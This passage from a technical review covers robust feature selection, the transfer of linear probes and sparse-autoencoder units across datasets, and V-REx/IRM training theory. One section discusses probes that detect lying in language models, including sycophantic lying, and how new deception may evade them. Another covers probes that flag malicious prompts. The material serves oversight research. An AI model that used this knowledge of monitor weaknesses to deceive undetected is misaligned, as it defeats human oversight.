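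The theory does not really explain these gains. It concerns a small set of stable variables among a great many others, but in the photograph experiment Du and Banerjee set only 12% of the weights to zero and kept the other 88%. Accuracy was still 15 points lower than for a network trained without the shortcut.

### Variables for separately trained models

Sometimes developers choose variables once and then train a new model at each site. For example, a health system might cut a long questionnaire to a few questions and let each clinic fit its own model to the answers. In *Distributionally Robust Feature Selection*, Swaroop, Krishnamurti and Wilder (2025) look for the k variables that minimise the largest error in any population when each population has its own model.

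Like Malarkkan and colleagues, they replace the yes-or-no choice of variables with a continuous one, but they add noise to each variable instead of multiplying it by a weight. A model could undo a multiplication by 0.5 by doubling its coefficient, whereas noise removes information. The method first fits one predictor per population. It then adjusts the noise on each variable to preserve those predictions as well as possible in the population where they degrade most, while a penalty discourages low noise. Finally, it selects the k variables with the least noise.

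For squared error, Swaroop and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising the worst population's error with noisy variables. They do not prove that the method finds the best set of k variables or that its selection will work in other populations.

Their first simulation has three populations and 15 variables, of which the method may select five:

- A, 40% of the data: Y = 8X₀ + 6X₁ − 4X₂ + 3X₃ + 2X₄
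- B, 35%: Y = −8X₀ − 6X₁ + 4X₂ − 3X₃ − 2X₄ + 8X₅ + 6X₆
- C, 25%: Y = 10X₇ + 8X₈ + 6X₉ − 5X₁₀

Each population also has a little noise. The table shows the squared error of a small neural network trained separately in each population, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The robust lasso repeatedly gives more weight to the populations it predicts worst.

| Selection method | A | B | C |
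|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso on pooled data | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Robust lasso | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The pooled lasso failed in A because effects with opposite signs nearly cancel. The average coefficient of X₀ is 8 × 0.40 − 8 × 0.35 = 0.4, compared with 2.8 for X₅ and 2.5 for X₇. The new method selected X₀, X₁, X₅, X₇ and X₈ with all three random seeds.

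Swaroop and colleagues' method did not always have a lower error than the robust lasso. When they added 35 irrelevant variables, the error in the worst population was 0.58 for their method and 0.42 for the robust lasso. In another simulation, where their method could select ten variables, its error in one population was 0.13, compared with 0.004 for the robust lasso.

On census data from California, Florida and New York, the method chose seven of 18 columns to predict household income. The resulting models explained 97% to 99% of the variance, against 69% to 77% with the robust lasso. Accuracy that high suggests that some column nearly repeats the target, such as another measure of income. If so, the result mainly shows that the other methods missed that column. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where the task was to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Accuracy was 91.8%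 for women and 78.6% for men, and the best competing results were 90.4% and 72.0%. All these tests used new people from the same populations used to select the columns.

The method ranks X₀ highest in the first simulation, although X₀'s relation to Y reverses completely between A and B. X₀ suits a clinic that can label enough of its own cases to learn which sign applies. A clinic that has to use a finished model from elsewhere needs a variable whose relation to Y is the same in both places, and X₀ is one of the worst available for that.

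## Selecting features inside neural networks

Unlike the columns of a patient table, the features inside a neural network are not defined or named in advance, so developers first have to extract candidates from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. They can then score each candidate on several datasets, treating each dataset as an environment.

### Directions and units

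A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to the activations of a fixed network. If h is the vector of activations for an input, the probe computes the score w · h + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other otherwise. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations. Fitting w requires labelled examples, and different datasets usually give different directions, even when they are labelled for the same question.

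Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, without labels, to rebuild a network's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. Each number is a unit, and many units respond to something recognisable, such as a phrase or a punctuation mark. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, into 131,072 units, of which about 47 are active at a time.

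A single unit's activity can serve as a score, or a probe can take many units as inputs. As with columns in a table, a unit that looks unstable on its own may be useful in a set because it cancels a disturbance in another unit.

### Filling a transfer table

A transfer table records how well each candidate works in datasets that played no part in fitting it.

1. Collect datasets that pose the same question under different conditions, and check that the labels mean the same thing in each.
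2. Fit a direction on one or more of the datasets. For a single autoencoder unit, decide only whether high activity indicates the positive class.
3. Compute the candidate's AUROC in each of the other datasets, without refitting it.
4. Give each candidate a row and each dataset a column, leaving out the cells where the fitting data and the test data are the same.
5. Rank the rows by their mean and spread, using one of the rules for combining them.

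An AUROC well below 0.5 means the candidate ranks the classes in reverse. The entry should stay as it is, because a user in a new environment wouldn't know to flip the direction.

Rows that omit different columns are hard to compare. Suppose every direction scores 0.95 on news headlines and 0.75 on legal texts and medical notes. A direction fitted on headlines then has a mean of 0.75 and no spread, while one fitted on legal texts has a mean of 0.85 and an SD of 0.10. The two directions are equally good, and their results differ only because each row leaves out a different dataset. Developers can avoid this problem by testing all candidates on the same additional datasets. To compare types of probe instead of individual directions, they can use leave-one-environment-out validation, which scores every type on every dataset.

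An autoencoder with 131,072 units is likely to contain many that are inactive on any particular task. These units are perfectly stable but useless, so selecting features by stability also requires a minimum mean.

### Truth probes

Researchers have filled many such tables for truth probes, which predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also used three existing tests of dishonesty, such as concealing insider trading, and built two further datasets:

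- In sycophantic lying, the model changes its earlier answer to a science question to match the stated belief of an invented user.
- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for the statements of a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on each other's data and on some of the dishonesty tests, but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. The probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance, partly because that dataset labels true statements as lies. A direction that tracked truth perfectly would therefore look very unstable across environments that included this dataset, so developers who want to detect false statements should leave it out or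 relabel it.

One probe fitted on all the datasets together scored highly on each of them. A broadly useful direction therefore exists, but probes fitted on a single dataset usually miss it. Ying and colleagues confirmed this by repeatedly fitting a probe to all the datasets and removing its direction from the activations. After removing several shared directions, they could still find directions that worked in one dataset but performed close to chance elsewhere. Accuracy within a single dataset doesn't show whether a direction is shared or specific to that dataset, so some comparison between datasets is necessary.

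The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even broadly trained probes. A table can also go out of date when the model changes. Probes fitted on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version further trained for chat.

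### Predicting transfer from geometry

Comparing two directions should indicate whether one will work where the other does. The usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, explained only 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets. Ying and colleagues explained 98% by weighting the comparison with the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in the test dataset:

similarity(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / [√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B)].

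Here w_A is the direction fitted on one dataset and w_B is the direction fitted on the dataset used for testing. Suppose activations have only two components, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. The directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6, which makes them look opposed. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92, because they differ only in the second component, which hardly varies.

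The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores in the test dataset, since a probe's score is w · h plus a constant and wᵀΣw is the variance of its scores. The probe fitted on that dataset separates its classes almost perfectly, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as classifying the examples correctly. This probably explains much of the close fit.

The measure helps explain why probes transfer, but it saves developers little work. Fitting w_B requires labels from the test dataset, and developers who have those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

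### Layers, tasks and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) made the tasks harder in small steps. Their factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country, and their arithmetic statements contained one, two or three operations. They fitted a separate probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B because activations change from layer to layer.

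At layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted on the simple city statements was almost perfect on similar statements. Its AUROC was close to zero on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because the pattern it had learned reverses when a sentence contains "not". At the middle layers, the same fitting procedure gave a direction that worked on both kinds of statement. A developer with only affirmative statements would have seen no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one, so the table should include the choice of layer as well as the choice of fitting data.

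Transfer also failed between tasks that look very similar. A probe fitted on counting claims about two cities scored 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe fitted on the five-city claims scored 0.82. The longer lists therefore contained a usable signal that the first probe did not detect. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model handles two cities by checking two separate facts instead of counting. If so, the two probes relied on different computations.

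The wording of the prompt also affects how well probes transfer. Probes fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to the simpler factual tasks, but they averaged 0.96 on those tasks when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Probes fitted without that question often did much worse on activations produced with it. A developer who changes the prompt after choosing a probe should therefore fill in the table again.

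### Which differences to include

Text datasets usually differ in several ways at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, studied three of these differences separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, and paired each one once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual. Probes on four small language models then predicted whether the answer was correct.

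On new textbook questions, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.775. The next table shows how much they lost when one thing changed.

| Change | Mean loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing styles | 0.10 |
| New corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| New corpus: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The AUROC of these probes falls to between 0.52 and 0.60 on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions, so a developer who used only specialties as environments would wrongly conclude that the probes are stable. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the format of MedQA barely changed the AUROC, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from differences in how each exam's writers compose wrong answers, but they did not test this directly.

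The gap between style and corpus is less certain than it looks in the table. For each style, the study reports the result from the layer that did best on that style's own test questions, which makes the loss from style look smaller. With other ways of choosing the layer, that loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, so it may be as large as the loss on MMLU-medical.

Fitting the probe on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 in performance on the three new styles and lowered performance on textbook questions by at most 0.03. If developers know which differences to expect, adding examples of them to the fitting data may therefore be simpler than selecting features for stability. The probe's threshold also needs checking, because the best value for one of the language models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four styles.

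Labels can also be inconsistent across corpora. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) used probes to predict the language level of essays from nine collections in seven languages. Mean agreement with the official level, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.587 on new essays from collections used in fitting to 0.379 on a collection left out. The probes' advantage over a simple model that used only the length of essays, sentences and words shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. However, one collection averaged the judgements of three raters, another relied on crowdsourced comparisons, and a third used the level of the course each learner attended, so some of the drop may come from inconsistent labels rather than the probes.

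### Averages within datasets and across them

How developers average the scores can change which probe ranks first. David and colleagues tested five types of probe that detect malicious prompts, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. A language model computes a vector of activations for every token, or piece of a word. Two of the probes are linear, and one uses only the last token's vector while the other uses the average of the last 16. The other three are small neural networks that combine the vectors of all the tokens by taking a plain average (MLP), taking a weighted average with learned weights (Attention) or keeping the largest values (MultiMax).

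Only seven of the datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so the mean, SD and pooled AUROC below use those seven. Accuracy covers all 29 datasets, weighted by size.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | SD | Mean − SD | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.918 | 0.057 | 0.861 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.879 | 0.084 | 0.795 | 0.839 | 82.1% |
| Linear, last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.127 | 0.736 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
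| MLP | 0.844 | 0.131 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.164 | 0.650 | 0.796 | 77.5% |

The attention probe has the highest mean AUROC within datasets, the 16-token linear probe has the highest pooled AUROC, and MultiMax has the highest accuracy. The attention probe ranks prompts well within each dataset, but its scores apparently aren't on the same scale across datasets, which lowers its pooled AUROC. An operator who can set a threshold for each source of traffic should prefer the mean within-dataset AUROC. The pooled AUROC is more relevant to an operator who has to use a single threshold, although it also mixes scores from probes fitted on different data.

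The mean and SD leave out some of the worst failures because AUROC can't be computed for datasets with only harmless or only malicious prompts. In a dataset of 2,500 harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools, each of the five probes wrongly flagged at least 97% of the conversations. In a malicious-only dataset of emails with hidden attacks, the last-token linear probe caught 79% of the attacks, while Attention caught 23%.

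Accuracy can be computed for these single-class datasets, but a probe can score well on them by favouring one answer. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% on the nine malicious datasets and 0% on the 13 harmless ones. Single-class datasets also create shortcuts during fitting because, as Fomin points out, any feature that identifies such a dataset also predicts its label. Developers would do better to include both classes in each environment from the start.

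### Autoencoder units under shift

If autoencoder units correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should rely less on accidents of the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the units whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a probe to them. They compared this probe with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, on eight tasks whose test inputs differed from the training inputs. The changes included translating the text and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

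The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on the changed inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried removing irrelevant units from three of the probes that had done badly. A language model ranked each probe's eight units by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top unit raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost under the shift.

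Choosing relevant units was not enough, as the example of detecting the phrase "living room" shows. The best unit had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. It responded to the English words and not to their French translation. Ranking units by spread over several English datasets would not have revealed this either.

In newer results, whether a probe on autoencoder features beats one on ordinary activations depends on the model. Fomin held out each dataset in turn from a collection of malicious and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder probe had a lower pooled AUROC than the ordinary probe, 0.838 against 0.912. On Gemma-3-27B, it was more accurate, 76.2% against 68.3%. In a partial repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, it was slightly less accurate at the same layer, 81.2% against 83.0%.

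Fomin also measured the stability of individual units, using a quantity called retention. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of unit j in a probe fitted on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when dataset i is left out. The retention of the unit is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

If a unit's coefficient is 2.0 in the full probe and falls to 0.06 when one dataset is removed, its retention is at most 0.03, so nearly all its weight depended on that dataset. Fomin called a unit a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 units with the largest coefficients, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a simple check on the pooled data would have missed them.

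Removing the shortcuts had little effect. Pooled AUROC fell by 0.1 percentage points on Llama, and accuracy rose by 0.7 points on Gemma. Fomin attributes this to other units carrying similar information and taking over. The small gain on Gemma does not come from a clean test, because the units to remove were chosen using retention, which is calculated from all the datasets, including the one held out for testing.

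Retention is also an imperfect measure of stability. If two units respond to nearly the same thing, leaving out a dataset can shift weight from one to the other even though both predict the label equally well in every dataset. And because retention is the smallest ratio, it does not detect a coefficient that doubles when a dataset is removed. Measuring each unit's predictions in each dataset would avoid both problems, although it would still mean evaluating units one at a time.

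### Units that reappear in every training run

Many papers call an autoencoder unit stable if it reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a unit as stable if each of the other two autoencoders had a unit with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

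This test uses neither labels nor new environments. A unit reappears because it helps reconstruct activations on the training text, and it can do so whether or not its relation to a label is reliable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a unit that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, yet distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. In that dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A punctuation unit could easily reappear in every training run, but it would be useless on a dataset where all the texts ended the same way.

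A unit's failure to reappear isn't evidence that its relation to a label is unstable either, because another run may divide the same information between two units, neither of which closely matches the original. The share of units that reappear also depends on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of units were stable when the autoencoder used 64 units at a time, but only 3% when it used 256. This drop reflects the autoencoder's setup and is very little evidence about whether the underlying features would predict a label in new data.

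Checking whether a unit reappears is still a sensible first step in interpreting it, and it need not take much compute. Lim and colleagues used six simple statistics of one trained autoencoder to predict which units would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.87.

### Evidence for a variance penalty

None of these studies ranks directions or units by their mean minus a penalty for spread and then tests the top-ranked one on held-out datasets. Retention comes closest, but it is a worst-case measure of coefficients, and using it to remove units barely changed the results. Researchers have also applied an invariance penalty while fitting a linear layer to a frozen text encoder, but that changes the direction instead of ranking existing ones. The transfer tables show that developers need some criterion beyond accuracy on familiar data, but not that a variance penalty is the right one.

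The published tables allow a limited check of whether the penalty would have changed anyone's choice. In David and colleagues' results, ranking the five probes from highest to lowest mean AUROC gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest SD, so the SD penalty leaves the ranking unchanged at every λ.

A similar calculation is possible with Fomin's results for Llama-3.1-8B, which give the accuracy of seven combinations of layer and token position on 17 left-out datasets. One combination has both the highest unweighted mean (81.4%) and the smallest SD (15.4 points), so again it ranks first for any λ. A small penalty does change which combination ranks second, because the one that ranks second without it has only a slightly higher mean than the next and detected just 29% of the attacks in one dataset. These accuracies have the weakness described above, since 11 of the 17 datasets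 contain a single class.

Accuracy and AUROC cannot exceed 1, so when most scores are high, a few very low ones both reduce the mean and increase the spread. Averaging over left-out datasets therefore already penalises much of the instability that ordinary validation misses. A separate penalty on spread would matter more when choosing between a candidate that is excellent in most datasets but poor in one or two and another that is decent in all of them.

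To test the penalty directly, researchers would need enough datasets to hold several out. They would rank the same directions or units twice, once with λ at zero and once with λ at a value fixed in advance, and compare the top-ranked choice from each ranking on the held-out datasets. If the two choices were usually the same, as in the two calculations here, they would need many tasks to show whether the penalty helps.

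## Penalising variance while a model is trained

Developers can also add a variance penalty to a network's training loss. The penalty influences which features the network learns, whereas ranking can only select among features that already exist. The simplest such method is variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

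### The objective and its gradient

V-REx minimises the sum of the risks in the m training environments plus β times their variance:

L = Σₑ Rₑ + β × (1/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²,

where R̄ is the mean risk. The gradient shows what the penalty does at each training step. Differentiating the variance gives (2/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)(∇Rₑ − ∇R̄). The deviations Rₑ − R̄ add up to zero, so the terms containing ∇R̄ cancel, leaving

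∇L = Σₑ [1 + (2β/m)(Rₑ − R̄)] ∇Rₑ.

The expression in square brackets is the weight on environment e. It is above 1 where the model does worse than the mean and below 1 where it does better. If the risk in an environment is below the mean by more than m/(2β), the weight is negative and the training step pushes that risk up. With two environments and β = 100, this margin is 0.01, so risks of 0.40 and 0.50 give weights of −4 and 6.

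Making a model worse on purpose can be useful because positive weights alone can't remove a shortcut like the colour in Colored MNIST. Colour lowers the loss in both training environments, so it also lowers any positively weighted average of the two losses.

### Colour and shape under the penalty

Kamath et al. use a simplified Colored MNIST that makes it possible to calculate the effect of β exactly. The label, the shape and the colour each take the value 1 or −1, and shape and colour are as reliable as in the original (75% for shape, 80% and 90% for colour). If the model predicts a × shape + b × colour and the loss is half the squared error, the difference between the two risks is

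R₁ − R₂ = 0.2 × b × (1 − a/2).

The risks are equal when b is 0, that is, when the model ignores colour. (They are also equal when a is 2, but the risk is then at least four times as high.) The next table gives the model that minimises the V-REx objective for several values of β.

| β | Shape (a) | Colour (b) | Weights on the environments | Mean training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
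| 0 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 1 and 1 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 3.7 and −1.7 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 7.0 and −5.0 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 7.9 and −5.9 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0 | 8 and −6 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Averaging the reliability of colour with the weights of 8 and −6 gives (8 × 0.80 − 6 × 0.90)/2 = 0.50. V-REx with a very large β therefore finds the model that average-loss training would find in an extrapolated environment where colour is right half the time and so doesn't help predict the label.

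As β increases, the coefficient on colour shrinks gradually, but test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75% when β passes about 62. This happens because the predicted class follows whichever feature has the larger coefficient.

Xie and colleagues penalise the SD of the risks instead of the variance. In this example the SD is proportional to the size of b, while the variance is proportional to its square. Adding an SD penalty to the mean risk stops the model from using colour once the penalty's weight reaches 7, whereas a model trained with V-REx still relies slightly on colour at any finite β. However, the SD has the disadvantage that its gradient jumps where the risks become equal.

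### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), or worst-group training, minimises the largest risk in any training environment:

minimise maxₑ Rₑ.

Worst-group training minimises the largest weighted average of the risks when no weight can be negative. It helps when a model performs poorly in a rare or difficult environment, but it has the same weakness as ranking candidates by their worst environment. In the simplified example, it gives the best model for the environment where colour is right 80% of the time. Its coefficients are 0.35 for shape and 0.49 for colour, so its decisions still follow colour.

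Krueger and colleagues also tried a version of worst-group training with negative weights. If no weight may fall below a limit q, the worst weighted average is

(1 − mq) maxₑ Rₑ + q Σₑ Rₑ.

The minimax version of risk extrapolation trains a model on the worst-case weighted sum of its risks across environments, where the weights sum to one and each has a lower limit. A limit of zero gives worst-group training, and a negative limit allows extrapolation. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" reports that V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks instead, is simpler, more stable and more effective than the minimax version.

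### Invariant risk minimisation

With φ for the learned representation and w for the classifier that uses it, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on φ in every training environment.

Checking that condition requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment each time φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical approximation called IRMv1. It treats the network's output φ as the prediction, multiplies it by a number w, and penalises the derivative of the risk at w = 1:

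Σₑ [Rₑ(φ) + λ (dRₑ(wφ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk. IRMv1 therefore tests whether the same scale is best in every environment. V-REx instead tests whether the risks are equal, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

### The original results

On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, in per cent.

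| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax version | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Worst-group training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Average-loss training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Average-loss training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

V-REx lost 16 points in training and gained 52 in the test environment. However, its settings were tuned on the test set, which developers could not do for a hospital they had never seen.

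Results were most sensitive to when the penalty was increased. The best came from training for about 100 passes through the data with a small penalty and then raising it sharply. If the penalty is high from the start, the network tends to learn to make the same prediction for every input. If it rises too late, the network has already memorised the training examples. The risks are then close to zero in every environment, so their variance is too, even if the network relies on colour.

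Krueger and colleagues suggest raising the penalty when accuracy on the training examples starts to exceed accuracy on new examples from the same distribution. Developers can check this without the test environment. But the idea came from observing training runs on Colored MNIST, and they leave testing it on other tasks to future work.

A second set of experiments varied both the reliability of colour and the mix of classes, digits or shades between the training environments. V-REx did better than IRMv1 in all three cases. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRMv1 never did better than chance, while V-REx did so in only 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

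The advantage disappeared on standard image benchmarks when researchers chose the settings using only data from the training environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

These differences are about as large as the reported uncertainties. On this suite's version of Colored MNIST, which averages over several test environments, V-REx scored 52.1% and average-loss training scored 52.0%. The large gain on the original task therefore depended partly on having a way to find the right settings.

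V-REx did better in an experiment with simulated robots. The robots received a noisy reading of their state and a noise-free copy of part of that state. The copy was multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in testing. V-REx beat both other methods on two tasks, with settings chosen on a third task. This was a fairer test than Colored MNIST, although the shortcut was still artificial.

### When equal risks identify causes

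Krueger and colleagues prove that exactly equal risks can force a model to use the causes of the label. Their theorems require three conditions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism that produces the label never changes.
- The label is equally noisy for every value of the inputs.

For linear models with squared error, the theorem also requires three interventions on each input variable, each setting it to a different constant, so a model with ten inputs needs 30. To see why three are needed, suppose the model's coefficient on one input is wrong by d. Setting that input to x adds dx to the prediction error, so the expected squared error is a quadratic function of x. A quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points, so the expected squared error can't be the same under all three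 interventions unless d is 0.

A second theorem covers models of any form, but it assumes equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. These interventions produce infinitely many environments, so the theorem explains the principle but can't be used to work out how many environments a project needs.

The condition on noise matters a great deal in practice. In the earlier example where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, unequal noise in Y made a ranking by spread favour the effect over the cause. Varying the noise in Y and in X₂ separately shows when V-REx makes the same mistake:

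- X₁ has variance 1.
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance v.
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance u.

The expected squared error of the prediction aX₁ + bX₂ is

(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²v + b²u.

If only u differs between environments, the risks are equal only when b is 0. The best choice for a is then 1, so V-REx correctly predicts from the cause alone. If only v differs, the risks are equal only when b is 1. The best choice for a is then 0, so V-REx predicts from the effect alone.

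Suppose v is 1 in one hospital and 4 in another, while u is 1 in both. The table compares three models, including their errors in a new hospital where v is 1 and u is 9.

| Model | Prediction | Error where v = 1 | Error where v = 4 | Error in the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | X₁ | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Average-loss training | 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 4.67 |
| V-REx, very large β | X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

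V-REx does worse than average-loss training in all three hospitals. The same fault appeared in simulations with more variables, where Krueger and colleagues compared the learned coefficients with the true ones. When the noise in the label varied, the average squared error of V-REx's coefficients reached 19.2 in one case, compared with 0.10 for IRMv1. Subtracting the label's variance from each environment's risk did not solve the problem and made results worse in cases where V-REx had worked well.

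Labels computed by a simulation have no random noise, so they suit V-REx better. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) predicted how much energy a block of uneven material stores when stretched. In one benchmark, the stiffest parts of the block were 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background in training, and 75 or 50 times in testing. Across six benchmarks, risk extrapolation and related methods beat average-loss training in most cases, but Yuan and colleagues still see a need for methods that handle more kinds of shift.

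### Too few environments

A different objection is that V-REx and IRM can accept a model that relies on unstable measurements, even when the noise is equal everywhere. Suppose that a model can use two unstable measurements, each with noise of variance 1. They average 2 and 1 for ill patients in hospital A, and 1 and 2 in hospital B. The averages for healthy patients have the opposite signs. The sum of the two measurements therefore averages 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals. A model that uses the sum has equal risks, and the same classifier is best in both hospitals, so both methods would accept it.

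The sum alone classifies 98% of patients correctly, so both methods would also prefer it to a stable measurement that averages 1 and is right 84% of the time. In a hospital where the two measurements average −2 and −1 for ill patients, the sum would be right only 2% of the time. A third training hospital with averages of 3 and 1 would reveal the problem, because the sum would average 4 there instead of 3.

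*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear features. A combination of unstable features looks stable if it satisfies one equation for each environment. If there are at least as many unstable features as environments, such a combination normally exists, and IRM selects it because it lowers the risk. If there are more environments than unstable features, IRM finds the best stable predictor. Few projects meet this condition, because images may contain thousands of unstable features. The paper states that all its results extend to V-REx and similar methods.

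"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a more pessimistic result for non-linear models. It constructs a network that uses only stable features for inputs close to the training data and behaves like a network trained on average loss for all other inputs. With many unstable features, almost every training example counts as close, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny and the network looks invariant. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every input falls outside that region, and the network relies on unstable features. If those features reverse their relation to the label, accuracy can fall almost to zero.

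The proof shows that such a network exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. As Kamath et al. point out, the proof also depends on environments that barely overlap, so that the network can classify inputs by environment. In Colored MNIST, the training and test environments contain the same kinds of image in different proportions, so this construction would not work there.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

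Kamath et al. show that IRMv1 can fail where full IRM succeeds, even with unlimited data and infinitely many environments. They change the simplified Colored MNIST so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives each model's expected loss. The third model satisfies the IRMv1 condition exactly in both training environments.

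| Model | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three models choose the same class for every input, because shape is now the stronger feature. They differ in confidence, and the IRMv1 solution does worse in the last environment than average-loss training does.

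IRMv1 accepts the false solution, 0.625 × shape + 0.33 × colour, because it tests only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would help. When shape and colour disagree, the solution predicts 0.29 in the direction of shape, but the true average of the label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. When they agree, it predicts 0.96, and the true averages are 0.95 and 0.93. The predictions are therefore too low when shape and colour disagree and too high when they agree. These errors balance, so rescaling the predictions would not help in either environment. Full IRM rejects the solution because it allows any correction to the predictions, and the best correction differs between the environments.

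### Pareto training

The false solution's losses differ (0.15 and 0.17), so a variance penalty can detect it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues use this to repair IRMv1 in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022). They prove that combining the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties recovers the IRM solution in all the simplified environments of this type.

Adding a second penalty means choosing a second weight, and sometimes no weights lead to the desired model. Suppose that three models have these average losses and penalties:

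- A: loss 0.20, penalty 0.10
- B: loss 0.32, penalty 0.04
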